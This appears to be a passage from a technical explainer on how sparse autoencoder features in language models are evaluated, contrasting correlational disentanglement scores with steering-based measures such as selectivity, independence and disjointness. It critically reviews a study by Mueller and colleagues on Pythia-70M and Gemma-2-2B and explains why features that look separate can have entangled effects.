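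Mueller and colleagues measure how much steering changes the probe's logit for each value. This logit is closely related to the value's log-odds, which are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a value with probability $p$, but the two are not identical when a probe has several logits. Effects on probabilities are harder to compare because probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0. For example, raising the log-odds by 2 takes a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but takes 0.98 only to 0.997.

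If a probe confused tense with sentiment, steering one would appear to change the other even if it didn't. To rule this out, Mueller and colleagues trained the final-layer probes on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, then checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. The check covers ordinary sentences but not activations steered to five times a feature's maximum.

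The test measures what the later layers do with the edit, but it judges the result with a probe rather than by the text the model writes. Mueller and colleagues looked at the text in only a few examples. Given the prompt "Once upon a time," unsteered Gemma-2-2B continued with a story about a box of pencils. After they steered a feature for the science domain, it wrote about a girl with congenital heart disease and explained the condition.

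Sparse shift autoencoders are an exception. Mueller and colleagues train them on the final layer, which the probes also read, so there seem to be no layers between the edit and the probe. For these autoencoders, the test shows how the edit changes a probe's output, but not how the model responds to it.

### Feature selectivity and concept independence

Repeating the procedure for every feature gives a matrix $S$, where $S_{ij}$ is the change in the log-odds of concept $j$ when researchers steer the feature for concept $i$. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the others are off-target effects.

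Feature selectivity compares the intended effect with the rest of its row:

$$\mathrm{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |S_{ij}|}$$

Concept independence compares it with the rest of its column:

$$\mathrm{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |S_{ji}|}$$

The sums also leave out other values of the same concept. Making a text more positive should make it less negative, so a drop in negative sentiment isn't a side effect.

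For example, take one value from each of three concepts and suppose the effects are as follows:

| Steered feature | Past tense | Positive sentiment | Science | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Science | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| **Independence** | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | |

The past-tense feature raises the log-odds of past tense by 2.0 and those of the other two concepts by 0.8 and 0.2. Its selectivity is 2.0 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 2.0. The first column gives the independence of past tense. The other two features change the log-odds of past tense by 1.0 and 0.4, so the score is 2.0 / 1.4, or about 1.4.

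The two scores can rank concepts differently. The past-tense feature is more selective than the sentiment feature, but past tense is less independent than sentiment because steering sentiment changes tense a lot. Selectivity is the relevant score for changing tense without affecting anything else, and independence is the relevant score for keeping tense fixed while steering other features.

A score of 1 is poor, even though it may look perfect. The denominators leave out the target, so 1 means that the off-target effects add up to as much as the intended one. For a selectivity $s$, the intended effect's share of the total is $s/(1+s)$. The shares in the example are 67, 50 and 86 percent.

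Neither score has an upper limit, so a single feature can change the average a lot. The average selectivity in the example is 3.0. If the science feature's total off-target effects fell from 0.5 to 0.1, its selectivity would be 30 and the average would be 11, even though the other two features had not improved. Mueller and colleagues report the highest score alongside the mean, which helps show when a few features dominate the mean.

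The scores also shrink as researchers measure more concepts. Suppose they add a fourth concept, and each of the three features changes it by 0.5. The selectivities drop from 2.0, 1.0 and 6.0 to 1.3, 0.75 and 3.0, even though the features are the same. A selectivity measured on four concepts is therefore not comparable with one measured on forty. The number of values in the denominator can also differ between concepts in the same study. The four concepts of Mueller and colleagues have eleven values, so a feature for one of the two tenses has nine values in its denominator, while a feature for one of the four domains has seven. If every off-target effect were a tenth of the intended effect, the tense feature would get 1.1 and the domain feature 1.4.

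Another weakness of selectivity is that it adds up readings from different probes. When a probe separates its training examples perfectly, the size of its weights depends largely on the training settings. If the past-tense probe's weights were twice as large, every number in the first column would double. The selectivity of the past-tense feature would rise to 4.0, and the selectivity of the other two features would fall to 0.6 and 3.3. Independence would stay the same, because each column comes from one probe. But independence depends on how strongly researchers steer each feature. Halving the effects of the sentiment feature would raise the independence of past tense from 1.4 to 2.2.

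Both formulas also use absolute values, so a feature that made texts less past-tense by 2.0 would get the same selectivity as one that made them more past-tense by 2.0. It's therefore important to check the signs on the diagonal as well as the scores.

### Disjointness

Selectivity and independence involve steering one feature at a time. Disjointness concerns what happens when researchers steer two. Write $\Delta_k(i)$ for the change in the log-odds of concept $k$ when they steer feature $i$ alone, and $\Delta_k(i, j)$ for the change when they steer features $i$ and $j$ in the same run. The features are disjoint if

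$$\Delta_k(i, j) = \Delta_k(i) + \Delta_k(j)$$

In the example, steering the past-tense and sentiment features together should raise past tense by 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 and positive sentiment by 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3. If past tense actually rose by only 2.2, that would mean that the features interact.

Two features can be perfectly disjoint and still have large side effects, because disjointness requires only that the side effects add up. Researchers who know the effect of each feature alone can therefore predict the effect of any pair. With eleven concept values, they would need only eleven measurements, without another 55 for the pairs.

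To test for disjointness, Mueller and colleagues steer two features at 0.1 to 5 times their maximum values, first separately and then together. They compute $R^2$ between the predicted and actual changes in the log-odds of one of the two target concepts. A value of 1 means the predictions are exact.

If the edit and the probe are at the same layer, disjointness is guaranteed. Each edit adds a vector to the activation, and the probe's logit is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so the effect of two edits together must equal the sum of their separate effects. This appears to be the case for the sparse shift autoencoders, so their disjointness provides no evidence about the model. For SAEs at the middle layer, the later layers could make the features interact, so the result is informative.

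### Reading the model's words: RAVEL

Other interventional measures look for the effect of an edit in different places. The most direct is to read what the model writes.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. A city, for example, has a country, a continent, a language, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude. Suppose a method has found a feature for a city's continent. The researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value. They then run it on "Paris is in the continent of", replace the feature's value with the recorded one, and see which word the model predicts next. If the feature represents the continent, the model should answer "Asia" instead of "Europe". With the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French".

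The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the model gives the second entity's answer. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes for which it keeps the first entity's answer, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is their average:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso})$$

An edit that did nothing would still get an overall score of about 0.5, the average of an isolation score of 1 and a cause score near 0. This is because Huang and colleagues generally use only prompts that the model answers correctly before the edit. It's best to look at the two scores separately.

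A perfect score may also be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that came to treat Paris as a Japanese city might reasonably place it in Asia too. That change would count as a failure in the isolation score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may not be separable in a given model, and treat this as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

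RAVEL also differs from the steering test in the values it uses. Huang and colleagues point out that most possible edits would set an activation to values that no input ever produces. RAVEL swaps in a value from another text, so the feature's new value is one the model does produce, though its combination with the rest of the activation may be new. The steering test uses five times a feature's maximum, which is above any value in the training sentences.

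Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapt RAVEL to SAE features in *SAEBench*, a set of eight measures for comparing SAEs. They train a mask to select which features to swap, instead of picking one feature for each attribute. They use 7,000 examples, half for changing the target attribute and half for preserving the others, and then evaluate the mask on 3,000 more. The score measures how well the best group of features they found controls an attribute, so it can be high even if no single feature does. They leave out the SAE's reconstruction error because adding it back frequently lowered the overall score by about 0.02. Some of the change in the output may therefore come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

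### Reading a probe on the edited activation

SAEBench has two measures that take less compute, both introduced in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024). Both set features to zero and apply a probe to the edited activation. The language model never runs on the edited activation, so neither measure tests the model's behaviour.

**Spurious correlation removal** measures whether deleting a few features can remove an unwanted concept from a classifier. For example, researchers train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The researchers then find the SAE features most closely tied to gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession. The score is

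$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{q_1 - q_0}{q^{*} - q_0}$$

where $q_0$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the deletion, $q_1$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $q^{*}$ is the accuracy of a classifier that learned the desired concept directly. If these are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.4, meaning that the deletion achieved 40 percent of the possible improvement.

**Targeted probe perturbation** doesn't need a biased dataset. Researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. For each class $i$, they set its most relevant features to zero and measure the accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of every probe $j$, whose accuracy before the deletion was $A_j$. The score is the average drop for the matching probe minus the average drop for the others:

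$$\mathrm{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If deleting each class's features lowers its own probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' by 0.02 on average, the score is 0.18. (The SAEBench paper prints the subtractions in the opposite order, which would make this −0.18, but treats higher scores as better.)

To choose features for either measure, Karvonen and colleagues score each feature by multiplying two numbers. The first is the dot product of the feature's direction and the probe's weights, which measures how much the feature moves the probe's logit. The second is the difference between the feature's average activation on texts with the concept and on texts without it. A feature that is equally active on both kinds of text scores zero.

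Karvonen and colleagues have a good reason to delete features instead of raising them. If a concept is spread over many features, steering a few of them may still change what the model writes. Deletion removes the concept only if the researchers have found all the features that carry it. In SAEBench, they try groups of 5 to 500 features and focus on groups of 20.

They also add the reconstruction error back after the deletion, which makes the deletion less complete. In the toy example, the error contains half of the past-tense signal, so setting the past-tense feature to zero would leave that half in the activation, where a probe could still find it. A low score may therefore mean that the SAE missed part of the concept, even if the features it did learn are cleanly separated.

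The main advantage of both measures is speed. Researchers can store the activations once and calculate everything else from the feature values, feature directions and probe weights. But a probe's prediction can change when the model's behaviour wouldn't. Suppose a model stores gender in two parts of an activation and its later layers use only the first. If the probe relies on the second, deleting the features that represent that part would make the probe fail, but the model would still choose the same pronouns. The later layers could also amplify a side effect that is too small to change the probe's prediction. Separately, Chanin (2026) advises against using either measure to evaluate SAEs because of concerns about reliability, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

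### Changing the text instead of the feature

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) introduced the older interventional robustness score for models that learn features from images. The score measures how much a feature changes when its own concept stays fixed and the other concepts vary. Despite the score's name, computing it doesn't involve editing any features.

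For a past-tense feature, a researcher would take past-tense sentences and compute the feature's average value. They would then do the same for past-tense sentences with each particular combination of voice, sentiment and domain, and record the largest difference from the overall past-tense average. After repeating this for present-tense sentences, they would average the two largest differences, weighted by how common each tense is. The score is

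$$\mathrm{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{average largest change with the concept fixed}}{\text{largest change with nothing fixed}}$$

A score of 1 means the other concepts have no effect on the feature, and a score of 0 means fixing the concept makes the feature no more stable. If the concepts don't cause one another, researchers can estimate the score from ordinary labelled data, even when the concepts are correlated.

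Because the score uses the largest change, it can reveal failures that an average might miss. Suter and colleagues describe a feature that closely tracked the size of a shape in an image. Among the 50 features they studied, it ranked in the top 18 percent on a disentanglement score similar to the one in DCI-ES. But moving or rotating the shape could change the feature substantially, and it ranked in the bottom 4 percent for robustness.

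Researchers still use the score. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) includes it as the interventional measure among the four in its main ranking of models. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) links the score to control, arguing that if each concept affects only its own feature, changing that feature will change only that concept in the generated data. This is plausible for a model that generates data from those features and has learned to reverse the encoding, but a language model's later layers were not trained to reverse an SAE's encoder. A feature could respond only to tense, and so have a robustness score of 1, even if steering along its direction also made gloomier words more likely.

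## What happens when the same features are scored both ways?

To compare the two kinds of score directly, researchers have to apply both to the same features. They also need texts with several known concepts, because if they measure only sentiment, they can't tell when steering sentiment has also changed the tense. Mueller and colleagues designed their study to meet both conditions. They first released it in December 2025 and published the final version in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

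Judging by the correlational scores, most SAE features in the study respond to a single concept, but when the researchers steered such features, many concepts changed at once.

### Sentences with four known concepts

The grammar builds each sentence from a template and a stock of phrases with known labels. Voice and tense determine the template, as in the passive, past-tense "The event was explained in the recent report". Sentiment determines the verb, such as "praised" for positive sentences and "condemns" for negative ones. Domain and sentiment together determine the subject, such as "The evil sorcerer" for negative fantasy sentences.

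Voice and tense have two values each, sentiment has three (positive, neutral and negative) and domain has four (news, science, fantasy and other). That makes eleven values and 48 possible combinations. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, or about 21 test sentences per combination. In the full training set, the four concepts are almost uncorrelated.

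The researchers also trained featurizers on sets of sentences in which positive sentiment and science were correlated at six levels, from 0 to 1. At 1, every science sentence is positive and every positive sentence is about science, so a featurizer could easily learn one feature for both. A merged feature can't match either concept perfectly on the uncorrelated test sentences, however well it did in training.

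Both language models are small by current standards. Pythia-70M has about 70 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B has over 2 billion. Mueller and colleagues chose them because other researchers had already published SAEs for both. The team trained its own ReLU, Top-K and SpADE SAEs on a middle layer and sparse shift autoencoders on the final layer. For comparison, they used the published SAEs, an SAE with random weights, the neuron baseline and linear probes.

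The ReLU SAEs are not very representative of the SAEs that people use in practice. On Gemma-2-2B they left only about half of their features at zero, as we would expect from an encoder with random weights, since about half of its outputs would be negative. The published SAEs left more than 99 percent at zero. The Top-K SAEs and the sparse shift autoencoders left between 91 and 99 percent at zero, so they are more informative about what sparsity achieves.

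### High marks from the correlational scores

Linear probes on the middle layer identified each value almost perfectly, and they did no better than chance on the values of other concepts. The model's activations therefore contained the concepts, and a low MCC means that the SAE failed to recover them.

Mueller and colleagues expected probes to have the highest MCC, because probes learn from labels. They expected sparse shift autoencoders to score highest among the unsupervised methods, because only those have a proof of identifiability. They also expected SAEs trained on the generated sentences to score higher than the published SAEs, because far fewer things vary in those sentences than in ordinary text.

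The first prediction held by a wide margin up to a correlation of 0.9. The second roughly held. Sparse shift autoencoders were the best or close to it, and Top-K SAEs also did well, except on positive sentiment. The third mostly failed, because the published SAEs did about as well as the best of the new ones, although sparse shift autoencoders beat them on Pythia-70M. Someone looking for a concept with an SAE may therefore not need special training data, provided the general training data is large enough.

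A second experiment gave similar results with a different correlated pair, past tense and passive voice. The main difference was that the published SAEs recovered past tense far better than the new SAEs did, especially on Gemma-2-2B.

The MCC of probes and SpADE stayed level as the correlation in the training data rose to 0.5, then declined. Part of the decline may be due to a change in how common the values were, rather than to the correlation itself. If a quarter of sentences are about science and a third are positive, the correlation between the two can't exceed 0.82, so the researchers must have changed these proportions to reach 0.9.

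The MCC of the sparse shift autoencoders stayed level as the correlation between science and positive sentiment rose to 1, and Mueller and colleagues write that the theory predicts this. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the proof, which requires some pairs of texts to differ in one concept but not the other. At a correlation of 1, every pair that differs in science also differs in positive sentiment.

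A less flattering explanation is that each concept value contributes little to the MCC. Science is one of four domain values and domain is one of four concepts, so science accounts for a sixteenth of the average, while positive sentiment accounts for a twelfth. If the correlations for both fell by 0.3, the MCC would fall by only 0.04. Even the separate correlations might not fall much, because a feature that merges the two concepts equally can still have a correlation of 0.71 with each on uncorrelated test sentences. The MCC can therefore stay level at a moderate value even when the two concepts are completely merged.

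#### One concept per feature, many features per concept

The MCCs were well below 1 except for the probes, so Mueller and colleagues used the DCI-ES scores to find out why. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. Each concept depended on many features, even though most features mattered for only one concept.

The neurons did less well. Their shortfall was presumably in disentanglement, since linear probes on the same activations were almost perfectly accurate.

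The high disentanglement score may be inflated, because Joshi and colleagues found inflation with large numbers of features. Mueller and colleagues also measured importance with an impurity-based method, the usual choice for decision trees, and tree-based classifiers gave raw pixels misleadingly high scores in Eastwood and colleagues' experiment. The lower score for neurons is somewhat reassuring, because the same method didn't inflate it to the same level. But there are far fewer neurons than SAE features, so an SAE with random weights and the same number of features would be a fairer control.

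Completeness is also hard to interpret for a large SAE, so the researchers counted features more directly with $k$-sparse probes. For most SAE types, the probes improved little beyond about ten features. Probes on Top-K and sparse shift features did best at every $k$ and nearly matched an ordinary probe that used the whole activation.

Neurons needed more dimensions. Their disadvantage was smaller on Pythia-70M than on Gemma-2-2B, perhaps because ten neurons are about 2 percent of Pythia-70M's activation but only 0.4 percent of Gemma-2-2B's. Among the SAEs, only the ReLU SAEs had probes that still improved between 10 and 50 features.

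Ten features is a lot for something as simple as the tense of a generated sentence. They may not be ten equal parts of tense, because a probe can also use extra features to correct errors in the first, for example by subtracting a feature that fires on the same words for a different reason. Either way, researchers who steer with a single feature, as is common, use only part of what the SAE has learned about the concept.

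### What steering changed

Mueller and colleagues first steered the feature that correlated best with each of the eleven values. Ideally, steering the feature for past tense would raise the log-odds of past tense, lower those of present tense, and leave those of the other nine values unchanged.

For every type of SAE tested, steering a feature generally raised the log-odds of its own value, but it also changed many values of unrelated concepts. These side effects were larger on Gemma-2-2B than on Pythia-70M.

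Mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the SAEs and training conditions, and mean independence ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. The best individual features scored higher. All of these averages are below 1, the score at which the side effects together equal the intended effect.

Small side effects can look large when they are added up over many values, so the score is easier to interpret as an effect per value. A selectivity of 0.29 means the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. A feature has seven to nine unrelated values, depending on its concept, with an average of eight. Each unrelated value therefore changes, on average, very roughly 40 percent as much as the target. If steering raises the target's probability from 50 to 88 percent, a change 40 percent as large in log-odds would move an unrelated value from 50 percent to about 69 or 31 percent.

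The same conversion gives two useful reference points:

- A feature with no preference for its own concept, which changed all values equally, would have a selectivity of about 0.13.
- A feature that changed each unrelated value by 5 percent as much as its target would have a selectivity of about 2.5.

The averages are closer to the first point than to the second. The SAE features do favour their own concepts, by factors ranging from about two to about seven.

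These figures are rough because an average of ratios isn't the ratio of the averages, and the probes for different concepts may have different scales. The eight unrelated values also belong to only three concepts. If steering sentiment makes the past tense more likely, it makes the present tense less likely by the same amount in log-odds, and the formula counts both changes. So a low score can come from two or three real disturbances.

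### Choosing features by their effect

The feature that best detects a concept might be the wrong one to steer. For example, one feature could respond to past-tense verbs in the input while another makes the model write them. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen by gradient attribution, which estimates each feature's effect on a final-layer probe.

The new features had much larger effects on the concepts at similar steering strengths, but their selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower. According to the researchers, this is because gradient attribution selects features with a large effect on the target and doesn't penalize effects on anything else. These findings rule out the simplest explanation for the poor results, which was that the first test used features with little influence on the output.

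The first version of the paper used gradient attribution throughout. It reported the mean scores below, with the score of the best single feature or concept in parentheses. The training correlation is between science and positive sentiment.

| SAE type | Training correlation | Pythia-70M selectivity | Pythia-70M independence | Gemma-2-2B selectivity | Gemma-2-2B independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
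| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.21 (0.47) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.21 (0.75) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.36 (1.00) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.33 (0.76) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.22 (0.29) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.42 (1.41) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.21 (0.51) |

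Mueller and colleagues take the high maxima as a sign that each type of SAE recovers at least one concept selectively. This seems generous, because only one feature in the table, at 2.74, is better than the 5 percent reference point. The next best has a selectivity of 1.21, so each unrelated value changes about a tenth as much as the target. That may be good enough for some purposes, but it is the best of eleven features.

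The best features also raise the mean, which obscures how poorly the rest score. For the Top-K SAE on Gemma-2-2B at a training correlation of 0.1, if the mean selectivity of 0.25 covers all eleven features and one of them scores 1.21, the other ten average about 0.15. That is barely above the 0.13 that a feature with no preference would score. On this measure, most steered features changed their own concept hardly more than they changed a typical unrelated value.

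#### Did correlated training data make steering worse?

Raising the training correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 had no consistent effect on the averages, although one would expect an SAE trained on data in which science is usually positive to have a science feature that also makes text more positive. Across the twelve pairs of means in the table, the mean rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two. The largest change was an improvement in the selectivity of the sparse shift autoencoder on Pythia-70M. One exceptional feature explains part of that improvement, but the average still rises from about 0.28 to 0.41 when each row's best feature is excluded.

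However, the averages are poorly suited to detecting this kind of harm. The training data linked the science domain with positive sentiment. A stronger link between them would add to only one of the science feature's seven unrelated effects and one of the positive feature's eight. The other nine features would not necessarily change, so even a large increase in those two effects could disappear in a mean over all eleven features.

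Samples of the models' writing do show some harm at the extreme correlation of 1. Gemma-2-2B wrote about a girl with congenital heart disease with a science feature from an SAE trained on uncorrelated data. It wrote about a "brave little girl" with a hole in her heart with the corresponding feature from an SAE trained at a correlation of 1, so the story was still medical but more admiring. On Pythia-70M, a positive-sentiment feature from an SAE trained at that same correlation produced a sentence about a "high-fidelity material in the air-conditioning system", which sounds more technical than cheerful.

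Mueller and colleagues observe that SAEs trained at a correlation of 1 tend to change several concepts in the text at once. They base this on a few examples and didn't count how often it happens. Pythia-70M is also hard to judge by its writing, since even without steering it continued the same prompt by repeating the words "the one who is".

### Additive effects

The disjointness results were very different. Steering two features together changed the log-odds by almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one alone. In the first version of the paper, $R^2$ between the predicted and actual changes was at least 0.98 in all but two cases. The exceptions were the ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.93 and 0.94 for a domain concept. Results were similar whichever method the researchers used to choose the features.

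Features did not interact more when their concepts were correlated in the training data, contrary to what Mueller and colleagues had expected. The results at a correlation of 0.9 were as good as those at 0.1.

So the features have large side effects, but the side effects are predictable. In principle, someone who had measured them all could cancel them by steering several features together. In the earlier three-concept example of selectivity, the past-tense feature raised past tense by 2.0 and positive sentiment by 0.8, while the sentiment feature raised them by 1.0 and 1.5. If the effects are also proportional to steering strength, steering the past-tense feature at full strength and the sentiment feature at about −0.53 would leave sentiment unchanged and still raise past tense by about 1.5. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because the researchers tested only positive strengths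 and because nobody can cancel a side effect on a concept they haven't measured.

Additivity is weak evidence that two features are separate inside the model. If the later layers responded in exact proportion to every edit, two identical copies of a feature would pass the test, since steering both would have twice the effect of steering one. The first version of the paper was therefore wrong to conclude from additivity that each SAE feature acts on its own subspace (its own set of directions in the activations). The appendix of the later version describes disjointness as an absence of interaction, which is what the experiment measured.

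Small interactions can also go unnoticed when $R^2$ is high. The strongest steering was 50 times the weakest, so the changes in log-odds varied widely, and an interaction that was small relative to that variation would hardly lower $R^2$. Such an interaction could still matter at the weaker strengths people might prefer in practice.

### How strong is the disagreement?

One could object that the two kinds of score don't really disagree. Completeness was low, and Eastwood and colleagues' proof guarantees a separate feature for each concept only if completeness is perfect too. Perhaps the correlational scores had already predicted the trouble with steering.

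Steering the features affected their own concepts, often strongly, but it also affected other concepts. Low completeness doesn't explain these side effects. Suppose past tense depends on ten features that each respond only to tense. Steering one of them should then have a weak effect on tense and no effect on sentiment. Mueller and colleagues had reasoned this way, and expected high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness to go with selective steering.

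The experiment therefore shows that high disentanglement isn't enough for selective steering. The paper also makes the stronger claim that correlational scores do not predict steering performance, but the evidence for this is weaker. All the SAEs had high disentanglement, so the score varied little, which makes it hard to tell whether it predicts steering performance.

The table of steering scores omits the neurons, which would have been the most useful comparison because their correlational scores were clearly lower. If steering single neurons were even less selective than steering SAE features, disentanglement would be a helpful but imperfect guide to steering. There is a hint of this in the later version of the paper, where the Top-K SAEs on Pythia-70M did comparatively well on both kinds of score. A sharper test would compare each steered feature's disentanglement with its selectivity,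 which would give eleven data points per SAE instead of one.

The table also omits probes, SpADE, the published SAEs and the SAE with random weights. Probes had by far the best MCC, but this experiment can't show whether steering along a probe's direction would be more selective. The published SAEs are the ones other researchers use, and they may have more or fewer side effects than SAEs trained on a narrow set of generated sentences. Without the random SAE, it is hard to tell how much of the measured selectivity came from training. The figure of 0.13 for a feature with no preference is only a rough substitute, because the researchers choose the best of thousands of features, and even some random features will favour a given concept.

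Comparisons between the types of SAE are also uncertain. The sparse shift autoencoders used a different layer from the others, which could explain a difference in scores. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the other SAEs generally did worse on the final layer in pilot experiments. Testing each type under close to its best conditions is a reasonable way to find out how well it can do, but not why one type does better than another. The table of steering scores also doesn't report variation between training runs, so a gap like the one between 0.25 and 0.30 may be due to chance.

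All the selectivity scores come from steering at five times a feature's maximum activation. Gentler steering might reduce the side effects more than the intended effect, or it might reduce both in proportion. The additive results make the second possibility somewhat more likely, but effects that add across features don't necessarily scale with the steering strength of a single feature.

Finally, the study covers four concepts with a few distinct values each, in generated sentences and two small models. Properties that vary by degree, such as formality, might behave differently. Mueller and colleagues say they kept the scope narrow because understanding when and why steering fails requires perfect labels for every concept in every sentence. Estimating how often it fails in practice would require larger benchmarks with many more concepts. Their averages are therefore better evidence that side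 effects can be large, even under favourable conditions, than of how large they would be for a typical feature in a current model.

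## Why can features that look separate have entangled effects?

In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, most SAE features responded to a single concept, yet steering one of them changed several others. There are at least five possible reasons. The model's later layers may mix concepts that the features represent separately. The feature that best detects a concept may not be the one that controls it. A single feature may carry only part of a concept. Strong steering may push activations outside their usual range. Finally, the model may link the concepts, in which case the side effect would not be the featurizer's fault. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

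### Mixing in the later layers

Suppose an activation has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first is 1 for past-tense texts and −1 for present-tense texts. The second is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. All four combinations are equally common. A featurizer with $f_1 = h_1$ and $f_2 = h_2$ gets a perfect 1 on every correlational score (MCC, disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness).

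Now suppose the later layers turn this activation into a tendency to write in the past tense, $y_1$, and a tendency to write positively, $y_2$:

$$y_1 = h_1 + 0.6\,h_2$$

$$y_2 = 0.5\,h_1 + h_2$$

Raising $f_1$ by 1 raises the past-tense tendency by 1 and the positive tendency by 0.5, so $f_1$ has a selectivity of 2. Raising $f_2$ by 1 raises the past-tense tendency by 0.6 and the positive tendency by 1. Raising both features together raises the tendencies by 1.6 and 1.5, which is the sum of the separate effects. The features are therefore perfectly disjoint, but each still has a large side effect.

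The correlational scores miss this because 0.5 and 0.6 describe what the later layers do, and none of the scores depend on that.

The scores can even rank two featurizers in the wrong order for steering. Suppose a second featurizer has $f_1 = h_1 + 0.6\,h_2$ and $f_2 = 0.5\,h_1 + h_2$, with a decoder that undoes this mixing. Raising its first feature by 1 changes the activation by (1.43, −0.71), which raises the past-tense tendency by 1 and leaves the positive tendency unchanged. This featurizer steers perfectly, but its MCC is only 0.88, lower than the first featurizer's, because each of its features varies with both concepts.

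A trained model could mix concepts like this, because the mixing does little harm on ordinary text. The past-tense tendency is 1.6 or 0.4 for past-tense texts and −0.4 or −1.6 for present-tense texts, so the model still gets the tense right every time, though with less confidence on some texts than others.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives the general form of the example. Let $\phi_j(\mathbf{h})$ be any quantity that the later layers compute from the activation $\mathbf{h}$. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$ changes that quantity by approximately

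$$\Delta_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j(\mathbf{h}) \cdot \mathbf{d}$$

The quantity is most sensitive to changes along its gradient, $\nabla \phi_j$. In the example, the gradient of the positive tendency is (0.5, 1) and the first feature's direction is (1, 0), so the side effect is their dot product, 0.5. A feature should therefore have more side effects if its direction overlaps with many of the directions that the later layers are sensitive to.

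Duan tested whether such overlaps can be predicted without steering. For each of 300 SAE features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's direction to the activation and counted how many features of a second SAE, at a later layer, changed by more than 0.05. In GPT-2-small, the best single predictor of this count was how closely the feature's direction aligned with its nearest neighbours in the same SAE (rank correlation 0.47). In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was how much the direction would change token scores if it went straight to the output (rank correlations 0.39 and 0.46). Predictions for Gemma-2-2B were weaker overall.

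Duan then used combinations of predictors to choose new features that should steer cleanly, and tested them on new texts. In Llama, these features disturbed 26 percent fewer later features, relative to the size of their effect on the output, than those predicted to steer least cleanly. The reduction was 13 percent in GPT-2-small and 4 percent in Gemma, and there was no reliable difference in Pythia.

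So geometry seems to matter, but a rank correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. The count is also a loose measure of side effects because it includes expected changes, such as those a past-tense feature makes to later features related to the past tense.

The featurizer's design also affects how entangled the effects are. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares an autoencoder trained with the usual sparsity penalty to an otherwise identical one trained with an L2 penalty, which shrinks features without pushing most of them to zero. Both could steer towards a target class, but the L2 version caused up to 4.9 times as much drift relative to the other classes. The paper measured drift as a change in distance from each class's prototype, which doesn't show how much the written text changed.

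### Mixing in the probe

The same example raises a doubt about the final-layer probes that measured the side effects. Suppose the later layers don't mix anything, but the probes do, with the same weights as before:

| Text | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Tense probe | Sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, positive | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Past, negative | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Present, positive | −1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
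| Present, negative | −1 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.5 |

Each probe's output has the right sign for its own concept in all four rows, so both probes are 100 percent accurate. Each matches the other concept in two of the four rows, which is chance level. These probes would pass the accuracy check that Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that the side effects don't come from the probes. But raising $h_1$ by 1 would raise the sentiment probe's output by 0.5 even if the model's handling of sentiment hadn't changed.

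This is a possibility and not a finding. On the four kinds of text in the table, a fully trained probe with an ordinary penalty on its weights would ignore $h_1$ when predicting sentiment, because using it doesn't help. But real activations are messier. For example, if $h_1$ and $h_2$ share some noise, a probe can predict sentiment better by subtracting a little of $h_1$ to cancel the noise in $h_2$.

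Comparing average outputs would be a better check than comparing accuracies. The sentiment probe in the table averages 0.5 on past-tense texts and −0.5 on present-tense ones, while a clean probe would average zero on both. A difference wouldn't show whether the probe or the model caused the entanglement, but matching averages would largely rule out the probe, at least for activations within the normal range.

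### Detecting a concept and controlling it

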